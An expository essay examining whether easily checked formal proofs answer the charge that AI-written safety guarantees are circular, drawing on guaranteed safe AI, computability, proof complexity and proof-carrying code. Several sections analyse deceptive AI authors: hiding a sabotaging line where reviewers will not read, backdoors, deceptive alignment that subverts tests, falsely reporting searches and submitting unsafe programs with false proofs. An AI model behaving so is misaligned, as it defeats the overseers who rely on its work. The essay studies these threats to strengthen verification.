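# Safety proofs written by untrusted AI: does easy checking answer the charge of circularity?

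## Why are safety proofs written by AI called circular?

A safety proof is a mathematical demonstration that a system will stay within stated limits, whatever inputs it receives. Engineers have long used similar proofs on chip designs, and a few groups have proved properties of an operating system. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed that powerful AI systems should meet the same standard before anyone lets them act. These proofs would be far too large for people to write by hand, so the researchers would have AI write much of them. Critics call this circular because the evidence of safety would come from the kind of system whose safety is in doubt.

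Proof appeals to these researchers because testing can find faults in a model but does not show that there are none. Developers now test a model before release, partly by having people attack it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months. Users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

### Formal proofs and guaranteed safe AI

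A formal proof is a finite sequence of steps, each allowed by fixed rules. Unlike a proof in a mathematics journal, it leaves no gaps for an expert reader to fill, so a program called a proof checker can go through the steps and accept or reject the whole proof. For example, a rule of logic allows the step "the motor is off" to follow from the statements "if the door is open, the motor is off" and "the door is open". The checker can confirm that this step fits the rule without any information about what a door or a motor is. Checkers are simple because they ignore meaning, but for the same reason they cannot show whether the motor really does stop when the door opens.

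Because of that second question, a proof alone is not enough to show that an AI system is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that give a system a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces the guarantee by showing that the system meets the specification, provided that the world behaves as the model describes. At best the guarantee is a formal proof. If no such proof can be found, it may be a proven upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. The definition also requires the world model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification.

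One of their examples is an AI system that checks whether a given DNA sequence is safe to synthesise. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make pathogens or toxic chemicals, and the world model relates molecular structures to disease. The guarantee is that, for any sequence the system lets through, the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. Even a flawless proof of this could be worthless if the biology in the world model were wrong or the specification left out a class of toxin.

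### Why AI would do the writing

The reason for using AI differs from part to part, and for proofs it is the amount of labour involved. Dalrymple and colleagues say that proving even fairly simple properties of ordinary software takes "highly specialised cognitive labour". Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 manifesto, *Provably Safe Systems*, cites seL4, a small operating-system core that people built together with proofs of its properties. That took "gargantuan effort", and protecting the world from dangerous AI would require such work quickly and at scale, which they think only AI can do.

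Writing a world model by hand may be impossible, not just slow. Engineers can describe the surroundings of an aircraft controller well enough, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could describe, entirely by hand, the surroundings of a system that deals with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. One approach they suggest is to have language models write the world model as a program, and they see it as an advantage that AI would then do most of the work.

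Writing specifications is the task the proposers are least willing to hand to AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep doing it, with help from AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) to make sure that nothing desirable is missing. Dalrymple and colleagues think that specifying safety conditions by hand "may still be feasible", but they also expect AI systems to suggest specifications, criticise them, and find cases in which two candidates give different answers. So a good deal of a specification may still originate with an AI.

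### The objection

The circularity objection takes this division of labour and asks what is left of the guarantee. Its premises, set out one by one, are these:

1. Before people rely on an advanced AI system, they need evidence of its safety that does not itself rest on trusting such a system.
2. A safety guarantee is good evidence only if its proof is valid, its world model accurate enough and its specification right.
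3. People cannot write all of this themselves, so advanced AI will write much of it.
4. The only ground for believing that the AI has written it correctly is trust in the AI.
5. So the guarantee rests on the very trust that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

Critics tend to put the point more loosely. In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter advised readers to discount the plan if they were not optimistic about safely using vast amounts of AI labour for safety work.

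The circularity objection differs from the more common complaint that the parts are too hard to build. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the agenda, sorts objections to the architecture into claims that one cannot get a good enough world model, good enough guarantees or good enough specifications. The circularity objection applies to all three parts. It could hold even if AI could produce excellent versions of them, because people might be unable to tell those from subtly bad ones.

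One way out is to dispute premise 3 and use an author that is not advanced enough to worry about. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training a proof-writing system that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns only from mathematics and computer science. The system would know little about the outside world and have no means of acting on it. It would fall below level 4 of the AI Safety Levels, a scale the AI company Anthropic uses to grade systems by how dangerous their capabilities are. Levels 4 and up refer roughly to human-level and superhuman intelligence. This approach looks promising for proofs, but it is hard to see how it could work for world models, since a system kept ignorant of economies cannot write a model of one.

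Tegmark and Omohundro raise a related worry about their own plan, which is to replace hard-to-read neural networks with ordinary code that people can prove things about. An AI that could convert all its knowledge into such code may already have to be at the level of AGI, and some researchers think that by then it will be too late. They propose instead that a second AI analyze the first and extract what it has learned. But people would then need a reason to believe the second AI's output too.

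### Mistakes and sabotage

Premise 4 is about trust, and an author can be untrustworthy in two ways. An incompetent author intends, insofar as it intends anything, to produce a correct proof or model but gets it wrong. A deceptive author produces something that looks correct because looking correct serves some other end. An *untrusted author* is an AI system that may be either, so its word doesn't count as evidence.

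A deceptive author is a much harder case than a careless one. Suppose an AI delivers a world model of 10,000 lines, and people have time to read 300 of them, picked at random. If the author is careless and one line in a hundred is wrong, the readers have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad line. They would then know that the model has errors, though not how many. But if the author wants the model to fail and needs only one false line to do it, the readers have a 3% chance of finding that line. People also don't usually read at random. They read what looks important or suspicious, and if the author can guess which lines those will be, it can put the false line elsewhere, and the chance of finding it may be close to zero.

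The numbers are invented, but the argument does not depend on them. Careless errors occur where the work is difficult, so a reader can learn something about the rest of the work from a sample. A clean sample is very little evidence about the rest if a saboteur chose where to put the errors. A good record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an author may behave well until there is something to gain by not doing so. Dalrymple and colleagues mention both problems in their case against relying on tests. Somebody could plant a backdoor in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who does not know the trigger. A system might also recognize features specific to the test environment and subvert the evaluation, which researchers discuss as "deceptive alignment".

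In a case between these two, an AI's errors collect where nobody looks, even though it intends nothing of the kind. If developers train a system by rewarding work that reviewers approve, training favours work that passes review, which is not quite the same as correct work. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general pattern, known as Goodhart's law, in connection with specifications. A measure that tracks what it is meant to measure well enough in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure. Knowing that no one meant to fool them is of little help to reviewers.

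So an adequate answer to the objection has to cover the worst case, in which the AI writing the proof is deceptive, and not just honest mistakes.

### The reply

The standard reply accepts that the AI writing the proof may be deceptive but denies premise 4. Tegmark and Omohundro give this reply in the questions and answers at the end of their paper. They agree that people can't realistically be expected to understand proofs about systems as complicated as large language models, but say that people need to understand only the specification and the program that checks the proof. They also agree that people can't realistically be expected to find such proofs, and propose instead that "We let a powerful AI discover the proof for us." They argue that this is safe because a proof is much harder to discover than to check, and because the checker can be a few hundred lines of code that people have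 written themselves. Their example is a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language with a large library of proofs. Elsewhere they state the corresponding rule that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker."

The claim that checking a result takes much less effort or skill than producing it is called the *generation–verification asymmetry*. The usual illustration is a needle in a haystack. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk on the same proposal, Tegmark (2023) said that it is much easier to verify that something is a needle than to find the needle. Dalrymple and colleagues repeated the comparison in a footnote the following year. They rank guarantees by strength, and the top rank goes to a proof so concise that people can read, understand and check it themselves. The footnote adds that for formal proofs the rank below is enough, since people need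 to understand only the simple program that does the checking, not the system or the proof.

The reply has a strength against deceptive authors that its proponents might well emphasize more. The saboteur in the earlier example succeeded because people could read only a small part of the work, but a proof checker checks every step. A false step in a formal proof breaks a rule however well it is hidden, so a correct checker rejects the proof, regardless of who wrote it or why. The guarantee still depends on the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right but that the proof itself does not establish. This includes the checker, the computer that runs it, the specification and the world model.

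The word "verifier" has two senses, and confusing them can make the reply look stronger than it is. In the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the verifier is the component that *produces* the guarantee, and it may well contain a large machine-learned system that searches for proofs. When Tegmark and Omohundro write that people need to understand only "the proof verifier", they mean the small program that *checks* a proof, which is more safely called a "proof checker". Dalrymple and colleagues also use this second sense in the footnote with the needle, although they use the first in the rest of their paper. A reader who misses the difference may think that the whole verifier of a guaranteed safe AI system fits into a few hundred lines of code.

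### What the reply leaves out

Omohundro has continued to defend the arrangement in online discussions, in one comment describing a "gatekeeper" between a complicated AI system and the world. The AI may run any computation, but it must provide both a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little computation, and lets the solution through only if the proof is valid. On this view, people can use untrusted AIs for much of the work, as long as they require proofs.

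When he and Tegmark first published the proposal, readers quickly pointed out a gap in it. One agreed that nobody has to trust the AI once there is a specification that the proof checker understands, but said that writing the right specification was the step that would need an AI. Another took the paper to be relying on AI to turn plain-language requirements into formal ones, and asked where anyone would get an AI safe enough to trust with that.

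Omohundro's treatment of DNA synthesis suggests how he would answer. He assumes a list of permitted sequences, drawn up for instance by a biosafety board, and asks only for a guarantee that the synthesis machine will make nothing else, so no machine has to work out which sequences harm people. This specification is far more modest than the one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which needs a model of how molecular structure affects disease. An AI doesn't have to write it, because the board handles the biology, and people can no doubt guard against other dangers in the same way. Where they can't, and an AI has to write the world model or the specification, Tegmark and Omohundro's reply as stated does not apply, because it covers only proofs. A proof checker won't reject a false statement in a world model, since the statement breaks no rule of logic. We therefore have to ask, for each thing the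 AI writes, whether checking it removes the need to trust the AI.

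## Why is a proof easier to check than to find?

One way to find out whether 8051 has any factors apart from 1 and itself is to divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 22 divisions leave a remainder, and the 23rd, by 83, gives exactly 97. Checking is much quicker, because anyone who has the two factors can multiply 83 by 97 and see that the product is 8051. This check is conclusive even if the person who supplied the factors is untrustworthy.

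The pair of factors is a *witness*, a single finite object that settles a claim once someone has checked it. No number can settle the claim that 8051 has no factor below 83 (other than 1) in the way that 83 settled the earlier claim. Showing that 7 does not divide 8051 rules out 7 but leaves all the other candidates. One can try all 22 smaller primes, but that repeats the search.

A shorter proof that 8051 has no prime factors other than 83 and 97 uses the theorem that a whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. Since 83 and 97 are both prime, there can be no others. Even a very large prime has a short proof that it is prime. According to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), researchers have known since the mid-1970s that testing for primes belongs to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.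 So a proof that nothing of some kind exists can be short, but it has to rule out all the candidates at once.

### Claims that something exists and claims that nothing does

Logicians call these two types of claim Σ₁ and Π₁. Both are defined using a program that takes a problem *a* and a candidate answer *w* and always replies yes or no after finitely many steps. R(*a*, *w*) means that the reply is yes. A Σ₁ claim has the form ∃*w* R(*a*, *w*), meaning that some candidate passes the check. A Π₁ claim has the form ∀*w* R(*a*, *w*), meaning that every candidate passes. The denial of a Σ₁ claim is that every candidate fails, which is a Π₁ claim because swapping the program's yes and no replies gives another check that always finishes.

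*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that the letters come from an older notation. "Some" works like an endless "or", which logicians wrote as a sum (Σ), and "every" works like an endless "and", which they wrote as a product (Π). One witness is enough to settle a true Σ₁ claim. A true Π₁ claim has no such witness, and if there are infinitely many candidates, checking them one by one won't settle it either.

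Kang and Kim apply this to computer programs that must never break a given rule, for example that a valve stays shut while the tank is under pressure. Let Viol(P, *x*, *s*) mean that program P breaks the rule within *s* steps on input *x*. Anyone can check this by running P on *x* for *s* steps. "P is unsafe" is the Σ₁ claim ∃*x* ∃*s* Viol(P, *x*, *s*). Its witness is an input that makes P break the rule and the number of steps it takes. "P is safe" is the Π₁ claim ∀*x* ∀*s* ¬Viol(P, *x*, *s*), which covers every input and runs of any length.

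This puts an attacker and a defender in very different positions. An attacker who finds one bad input has finished. A defender who has run a million tests without trouble knows that a million inputs are fine for as long as the tests ran, and has settled nothing about the next one. (The scheme only fits rules that a program breaks at some definite moment. "The program will eventually answer" is a different sort of rule, because a program that has not answered yet may still do so.)

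### The search for a proof

To establish that a program is safe on every input, the defender needs a proof. A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs because it does not check them one at a time. Suppose a program starts a counter at 0 and keeps adding 2. The counter will never reach 7, since it starts even and every step keeps it even. Being even is an *invariant* of this program, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

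"P is safe" is a Π₁ claim, but "there is a proof that P is safe" is a Σ₁ claim. For the second claim, the candidates are strings of symbols, the witness is the proof, and the check is the proof checker. The asymmetry that favoured the attacker therefore favours a defender who is looking for a proof. The standard reply to the circularity objection depends on this, because an AI can hand over a proof of safety even though it has no witness of safety itself.

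Checking a formal proof always ends, because the proof has a finite number of steps. For each step, the checker compares a line with a rule and with the earlier lines that the step uses. The length of the proof therefore limits how long checking can take, and people can calculate that limit in advance. Tegmark and Omohundro say that checking a Metamath proof takes time proportional to its length.

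Searching for a proof has no such limit. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed. With an alphabet of only two symbols, there are about a million strings of length 20 and about a trillion of length 40. They are still hopeful, because long proofs often split into parts. Searching separately for two halves of length 20 means trying about two million strings instead of a trillion. Splitting a proof this way requires guessing a useful halfway point, which Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to do well. But even with very good guesses, we don't know how long the shortest proof is or whether one exists, so we can't tell when to stop searching.

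### What a failed search shows

In 1936 Alan Turing proved a theorem that turns this practical difficulty into a general limit. In its modern form, the theorem states that no program can tell correctly, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt. Suppose there were such a program, D. Someone could write a second program that runs D on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what D predicts, looping for ever if D outputs "halts" and halting if D outputs "runs for ever". D would be wrong about the second program, so D cannot exist.

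The same limit applies to safety. Given any machine M and a program Q that breaks the rule, we can build a program that harmlessly simulates M, then runs Q if the simulation halts. This combined program is unsafe exactly when M halts, so a method that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would also solve the halting problem, which no method can do. Logicians call such questions *undecidable*. Whether a given statement has a proof is also undecidable in any consistent formal theory with checkable rules and a modest amount of arithmetic.

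Proposition 1 in Kang and Kim shows that, in a very general arrangement, no AI can get round the limit, however good it is. A *proposer* offers candidates one after another, and a checker tests each of them. The proposer can be any computer program that always produces a next candidate, so it can be an AI model of any quality. If no candidate passes within some budget of attempts, the loop answers "no". Every "yes" is correct, because a candidate has passed the check. But if the question is undecidable, the loop wrongly answers "no" in infinitely many cases.

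Suppose there were only finitely many wrong "no"s. Someone could list them in a table and check each "no" against it before accepting it. The loop and the table together would then always answer correctly, and so would decide an undecidable question. This argument holds however the proposer picks its candidates. A better proposer will find more of the existing proofs within a given budget, but "no proof found" remains unreliable. Without a budget, the loop eventually finds any proof that exists, provided the proposer gets round to every candidate, but it runs forever when there is no proof. Until a proof is found, nobody can tell from the failures whether one exists.

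The paper is a November 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Kang and Kim disclose that they used AI tools to write and verify it. That hardly matters for this proposition, since readers can check the argument themselves in a few minutes. The proposition rules out a general guarantee that a "no" answer is correct. But "infinitely many" errors need not be frequent, and the loop could still be right about every program anyone will ever run. Kang and Kim also note that the proposition does not apply where people know a computable bound on how far they have to search.

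If an untrusted AI delivers a proof of safety, or an input that breaks a program, people can check it. If the AI reports that it searched hard for such an input and found none, they have nothing to check, and a deceptive AI could send the same report without having searched. The standard reply therefore covers only what an AI finds, and the generation–verification asymmetry doesn't support treating an AI's failure to find flaws as good news. A failed search in mathematics wastes little more than computing time, but after a failed search in security, people go on relying on the system. Kang and Kim illustrate the danger with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

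### Why people can still prove particular programs safe

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), also a preprint, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems over an unlimited range of inputs can be at once sound (it never certifies a bad system), complete (it never rejects a good one) and tractable (it finishes in reasonable time). Any two of these properties are possible together. A proof checker is sound and tractable but not complete, since it rejects every safe program that arrives without a valid proof. Completeness seems the right property for a gatekeeper to give up.

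Part of the argument is also weaker than it looks, because it applies only to procedures that test the system without reading its code. Agarwal argues that a quick procedure can try only finitely many inputs, so it can't tell a good system from a bad one that differs only on other inputs. The paper's running example is a system that outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold. The system counts as good if the threshold is at most 0.05. If none of the test inputs falls between 0.04 and 0.06, the tests can't distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06. But a procedure that can read the code can look up the threshold, so a proof about the code is a way around this limit on testing.

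Undecidability means that no single method works for all programs, but a particular program may still have a proof. The program with the even counter, for example, has a one-line proof of safety. Kang and Kim compare this to mathematics, where people prove theorems all the time although no method can decide which statements have proofs. Engineers also choose which programs they run. They can design a program with its proof in mind and discard any design for which they find no proof, without having to determine whether it was safe.

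Rejecting every design that lacks a safety proof would sometimes mean rejecting a safe one. Suppose two searches run side by side for as long as needed, one for an input that makes a program break the safety rule and one for a proof that no input does. If every safe program had a proof, one of the searches would always succeed, and together they would decide whether any given program is safe. No procedure can decide that for all programs, so any consistent theory that can describe programs leaves some safe ones without a proof.

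Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this cannot happen with real computers. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. Since even the largest computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They are right that finiteness makes a difference. Turing's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, and one could in principle prove a real machine safe by checking every state it can reach. But a machine with *n* bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states. With 300 bits, enough to store fewer than 40 letters of text, it can have about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a proof exists, but the completeness theorem doesn't guarantee one short enough to find and check.

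### How long a proof can get

Longer proofs take more work to check, and some are enormous. One example comes from the problem of splitting the whole numbers from 1 to *n* into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed that this is possible up to *n* = 7824 but impossible for *n* = 7825. They used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. A computer can check a witness for 7824, meaning a split that works, in a second, but the proof that no such split exists for 7825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

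There is a much shorter explanation, but it depends on a claim about all possible splits, and nobody knows a short proof of that claim. The claim is that in every split that works up to 7824, the numbers 5180 and 5865 are in the same group, while 625 and 7800 are together in the other. Each pair forms a forbidden triple with 7825, so 7825 cannot go into either group. Heule and colleagues leave open whether the theorem has a proof that a person could read.

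The search took about 35,000 hours of processor time and the checking about 16,000, so checking took less time, but only by a factor of about two.

Spelling out more detail in a proof can make it faster to check. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, designed a proof format that lists which earlier lines each step uses, and in what order, so the checker doesn't have to work this out. On 280 problems from solver competitions, their checker took 14 minutes, while a standard checker took more than 30 hours on the same proofs without the extra detail. Another program first had to add the detail, which took far longer than the 14 minutes, but nobody has to trust that program because the checker rejects the proof if the added detail is wrong.

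Spelling out every step doesn't make a proof easy to check when even the shortest proof is enormous. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that *n* + 1 pigeons do not fit into *n* holes with at most one pigeon in each. SAT solvers typically reason by a simple rule called resolution, which combines two "or" statements and removes a claim that appears in one and is negated in the other. From "pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or hole 2" and "pigeon 1 is not in hole 1 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1", resolution gives "pigeon 1 is in hole 2 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1". Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial in the length of the pigeonhole formula bounds the length of its shortest resolution proof. *Computing sparse Fourier sum of squares on finite abelian groups* (2022) quotes a later lower bound of 2^(*n*/20) steps for large enough *n*. If 2,000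 holes are enough for the bound to apply, the proof needs at least 10³⁰ steps, for a formula of about four billion clauses. Even a more intelligent author could not write a resolution proof shorter than the bound.

A better set of rules does help. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) explains that the pigeonhole principle is about counting, which is awkward to express in resolution. The natural argument reduces *n* holes to *n* − 1, then to *n* − 2, and so on. If the rules also let the author introduce new symbols to describe each smaller problem, the proof becomes manageable. Stephen Cook found one whose size grows only as *n*⁴, according to *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022).

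People who want safety proofs would therefore choose a powerful proof system, but no choice removes the problem entirely. Suppose we could compute, from a theorem's length, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. We could then decide whether any statement has a proof by searching up to that limit, which is impossible in a consistent theory with enough arithmetic. So in any such theory, whatever computable limit we choose, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds it, and some proofs must be far longer than the theorems they prove. Whether the safety claims that people care about need such long proofs is an open question, though this is presumably less likely for programs designed to be easy to prove things about.

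### What is still unproved

The general claim that finding is harder than checking is a conjecture. Computer scientists state it using three classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short witness that a computer can check in polynomial time. coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a witness. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is a problem in NP, and the witness is a list of true or false values for its variables that makes the formula true. Some formulas, such as the pigeonhole formula, have no such list, and nobody knows whether every formula of this kind has a short witness that none exists.

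Most researchers believe that P differs from NP and that NP differs from coNP, but nobody has proved either. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) still treated P versus NP as open at the end of November 2026. A few days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a proof of a related conjecture about algebraic formulas, VP ≠ VNP, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that this does not automatically prove P ≠ NP. If NP does differ from coNP, every proof system with quick checking has true statements of ordinary logic whose proofs are all very long. If P equals NP, short proofs are never fundamentally hard to find.

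Even the example of 8051 is less clear than it seemed, because anyone who notices that it equals 90² − 7² can factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) without dividing by anything. Nobody has shown that the searches that look hard don't have shortcuts of their own, but there are conditional results. Atserias and Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find a resolution proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. For some stronger proof systems the question is open, and Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues (2026), in *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege*, give reasons to think that the same approach will not settle it.

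The reply to the circularity objection does not depend on a proof that P ≠ NP. If P = NP and someone found a method fast enough to use, people could find many safety proofs with an ordinary program and would have less need for an untrusted AI. A checker would still reject bad proofs, so the reply does not require checking to take less computation than searching.

### Cheap checking and sound checking

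A check is easy if it takes much less effort than producing the thing it checks. It is sound if it accepts only what is correct, regardless of who supplied it or why. The phrase "easier to check than to find" refers only to effort, but soundness is what removes the need to trust the author.

One simple test for primes is fast but unsound. It checks whether dividing 2^(*n*−1) by *n* leaves a remainder of 1, which computers can do quickly even when *n* is very large. Every odd prime passes, but so do some other numbers. From 2 to 999, exactly 170 numbers pass, of which 167 are prime and three are not: 341, 561 and 645. If the numbers arrive at random, someone who relies on the test will be right about 98% of the time when a number passes. If a hostile author picks the numbers, it can send 341, which is 11 × 31, every time, and the test will always be wrong. The success rate therefore depends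 on who chooses the numbers. Agarwal gives the extreme case, a procedure that always answers "aligned". It takes no computation and never rejects a good system, but it also accepts every bad one.

A sound check can take more processor time than generating the proof, as it did for the Pythagorean triples. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues also wrote a slower checker and proved that whenever it accepts, the formula is impossible to satisfy, even if the untrusted program that supplies the proof gives it wrong input. Regenerating the 200-terabyte proof took 508 days of processor time, and converting it to their format took another 871. Checking it took 2,608 days, about five times as long as generating it.

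The computation used to check the proof removed the need to trust the solver. Running the solver again would not have done this, because a second run can contain the same mistake. People still need to trust the *trusted base*, which here includes the program that translates the puzzle into a logical formula. In the work of Heule and colleagues, that program is 19 lines long.

Easy checking also matters because, if checking a whole proof takes too much time or computation, people will be tempted to check only a sample, which is little protection against sabotage. When checking is easy, they can insist on a full check, but that protects them only if the checker is sound. Soundness is itself a Π₁ claim, since it covers every string that an author might ever submit to the checker, so a long record of correct verdicts does not establish it.

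## How can people use a proof whose author they do not trust?

Operating system designers faced a small version of this problem in the 1990s. A program that filters network traffic runs fastest inside the core of the operating system, but a faulty or hostile program there can damage everything else on the machine. One safeguard is a digital signature, which shows who wrote the program. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula considered this weak because even trusted people make mistakes and may act maliciously. He proposed letting anyone submit a program if it came with a safety proof that the receiving computer could check.

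### Proof-carrying code

The method has five steps. The host is whoever owns the computer, and the author is whoever wants to run a program on it.

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It contains rules for working out what an author has to prove about a given program, the axioms that a proof may use, and a description of what will be true when the program starts. The host has to trust the people who wrote the policy.
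2. The author writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both. The host doesn't have to trust the author or any tool that the author used.
3. The host's computer applies the published rules to the program and derives the statement that needs a proof. The host has to trust the software that does this.
4. A proof checker tests whether the author's proof is a valid proof of that statement. The host has to trust the checker.
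5. If the proof passes, the computer runs the program. If not, it rejects the program. The host has to trust that the processor behaves as the policy's rules assume.

The host itself derives the statement to be proved. Otherwise, the author could send a dangerous program with a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 1 + 1 = 2.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) gives a small example. An operating system keeps two words of memory for each user, a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it may not access anyone else's words. Someone submits a program of seven instructions that adds 1 to the data word when the tag allows it. The host's computer goes through the program from the last instruction to the first and collects a condition for every access to memory. The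 result is a single statement that, if the starting conditions hold, both words are readable and the data word is writable whenever the tag is not zero. The author's proof has to derive exactly this statement from the axioms. Checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

Suppose somebody tampers with the submission on its way to the host. If they change the program, the statement to be proved will probably change too, and the old proof will no longer prove it. If they change the proof, it will probably be invalid or prove something else. They might change both so that the check still succeeds, but then they have written another program that obeys the policy, and the host can safely run it. So the host does not need to know who wrote the program or whether it received the original version.

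Necula and Lee also measured how long it took to find and check proofs. They wrote four network filters of 8 to 47 instructions. When their theorem prover needed no help, it found a proof in 5 to 10 seconds. Checking took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, so finding a proof took thousands of times longer. They admitted that the prover was "a toy", and a better one would have narrowed the gap. The checker was about five pages of C code.

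Their prover sometimes got stuck until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic, for example that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. This is harmless as long as the host decides which facts count as axioms, because an author who could add axioms freely could add the statement it was supposed to prove.

Tegmark and Omohundro want an AI to write the proof, and they would also extend the last step from operating systems to physical devices. Graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesis machines would act only when given a valid proof that the action meets the specification.

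### A tank that cannot overflow

Many programs contain loops, and a proof about a loop needs an invariant. Necula has the proof's author supply it, because he considers finding a strong enough invariant the main difficulty in producing such proofs. Checking a proposed invariant is much easier than finding one.

A tank can hold 10 units of water and starts empty. A program controls the inlet valve and reads the level at the start of every step. If the level is below 8, the program opens the valve for that step, letting in at most 1 unit. If the level is 8 or above, it keeps the valve closed. Water may drain out at any time. We want to be sure that the tank never overflows, however long the program runs.

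Kang and Kim note that the invariant in a safety proof must also rule out a violation. Here the invariant is "the level is at most 9". Let *x* be the level before a step and *y* the level after it.

1. At the start the level is 0, and 0 ≤ 9.
2. Suppose that *x* ≤ 9 before some step.
3. Either *x* < 8 or *x* ≥ 8.
4. If *x* < 8, the valve is open, so *y* ≤ *x* + 1, and therefore *y* < 9.
5. If *x* ≥ 8, the valve is closed, so *y* ≤ *x*, and therefore *y* ≤ 9 by line 2.
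6. In both cases *y* ≤ 9.
7. By lines 1 and 6, the level is at most 9 after every step.
8. Since 9 < 10, the tank never overflows.

Only three facts in this proof come from the description of the tank: the level starts at 0, it rises by at most 1 when the valve is open, and it does not rise when the valve is closed. The rest is logic and arithmetic. To check line 4, for instance, a proof checker needs the rule that one may add 1 to both sides of an inequality. (A real formal proof would spell out each line in several smaller ones.)

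The checker takes only the policy, the program and the proof as input. It doesn't use the author's identity or motives, so it gives the same verdict on the same input whether an engineer, an honest AI or a malicious AI sent it.

Suppose the AI trying to cause a flood submits a program that closes the valve only at 9.5. The level can then rise from 9.4 to 10.4. The AI might try to reuse the old proof by writing in line 4 that if *x* < 9.5, then *y* < 9. But adding 1 to both sides gives only *y* < 10.5, so the checker rejects the line. No other invariant would work either, because an invariant must be true at the start and stay true after every step. It would therefore hold for every level the program can reach, including 10.4, and could not rule out an overflow.

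An honest author can also fail. For the original program, the checker would reject the invariant "the level is at most 8", because the level can go from 7.5 to 8.5. The program is safe, but this invariant does not prove it. The author loses only time and can try again.

### Large tools and a small kernel

Writing a proof about a real program by hand in steps this small is impractical, so people use a proof assistant, a program that helps them write formal proofs and then checks the result. Proof assistants contain a lot of code, for example to search for missing steps or fill in details the user left out, and some of it will have bugs. If people had to trust all of that code, they would be little better off than if they trusted the author.

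The usual solution is to let only a small part of the proof assistant, the kernel, decide what counts as proved. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces this design to LCF, a system that began at Stanford and took its lasting form in Edinburgh. In Edinburgh LCF, a theorem is a special type of data, and only the functions in the kernel can create data of that type. Each function corresponds to a rule of logic. For instance, one takes the theorem "A" and the theorem "if A, then B" and returns the theorem "B". Other programs may call these functions in any order, so a search tool can be as large and unconventional as its designer wishes. A bug may cause the tool to fail or to prove something useless, but the tool cannot produce a false theorem as long as the kernel is correct.

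This protection depends on the programming language, which has to stop other code from creating theorems directly. An untrusted author who controls the machine might get around that restriction. The *de Bruijn criterion* avoids this problem by requiring a proof assistant to write out each proof in full, so that a small independent program can check it. It is named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who started Automath, an early proof-checking project, in the late 1960s. The criterion suits an untrusted AI well because the AI can work on its own computers with any tools it likes and hand over only a file, which people can check on a machine the AI has never touched.

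People who distrust the checker can also write their own. In Necula and Lee's system, checking a proof follows a few simple rules, and they expected that any programmer who did not trust the public checker could easily write a replacement.

Metamath's checker is smaller than most. It does little more than substitute expressions for the variables in an earlier statement and compare the result, symbol by symbol, with what the proof requires, so Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a checker needs only 300 lines of Python. It is this small partly because the rules of logic are in a separate file of axioms, which people also have to trust. Lean, the proof assistant in most of the recent work with AI, builds more of the logic into its kernel, which has several thousand lines. That is still tiny compared with Lean's main mathematical library, which Yao puts at more than two million lines by 2025.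 Someone who relies on a theorem in the library needs to understand the definitions in its statement, but can leave checking the proofs to the kernel.

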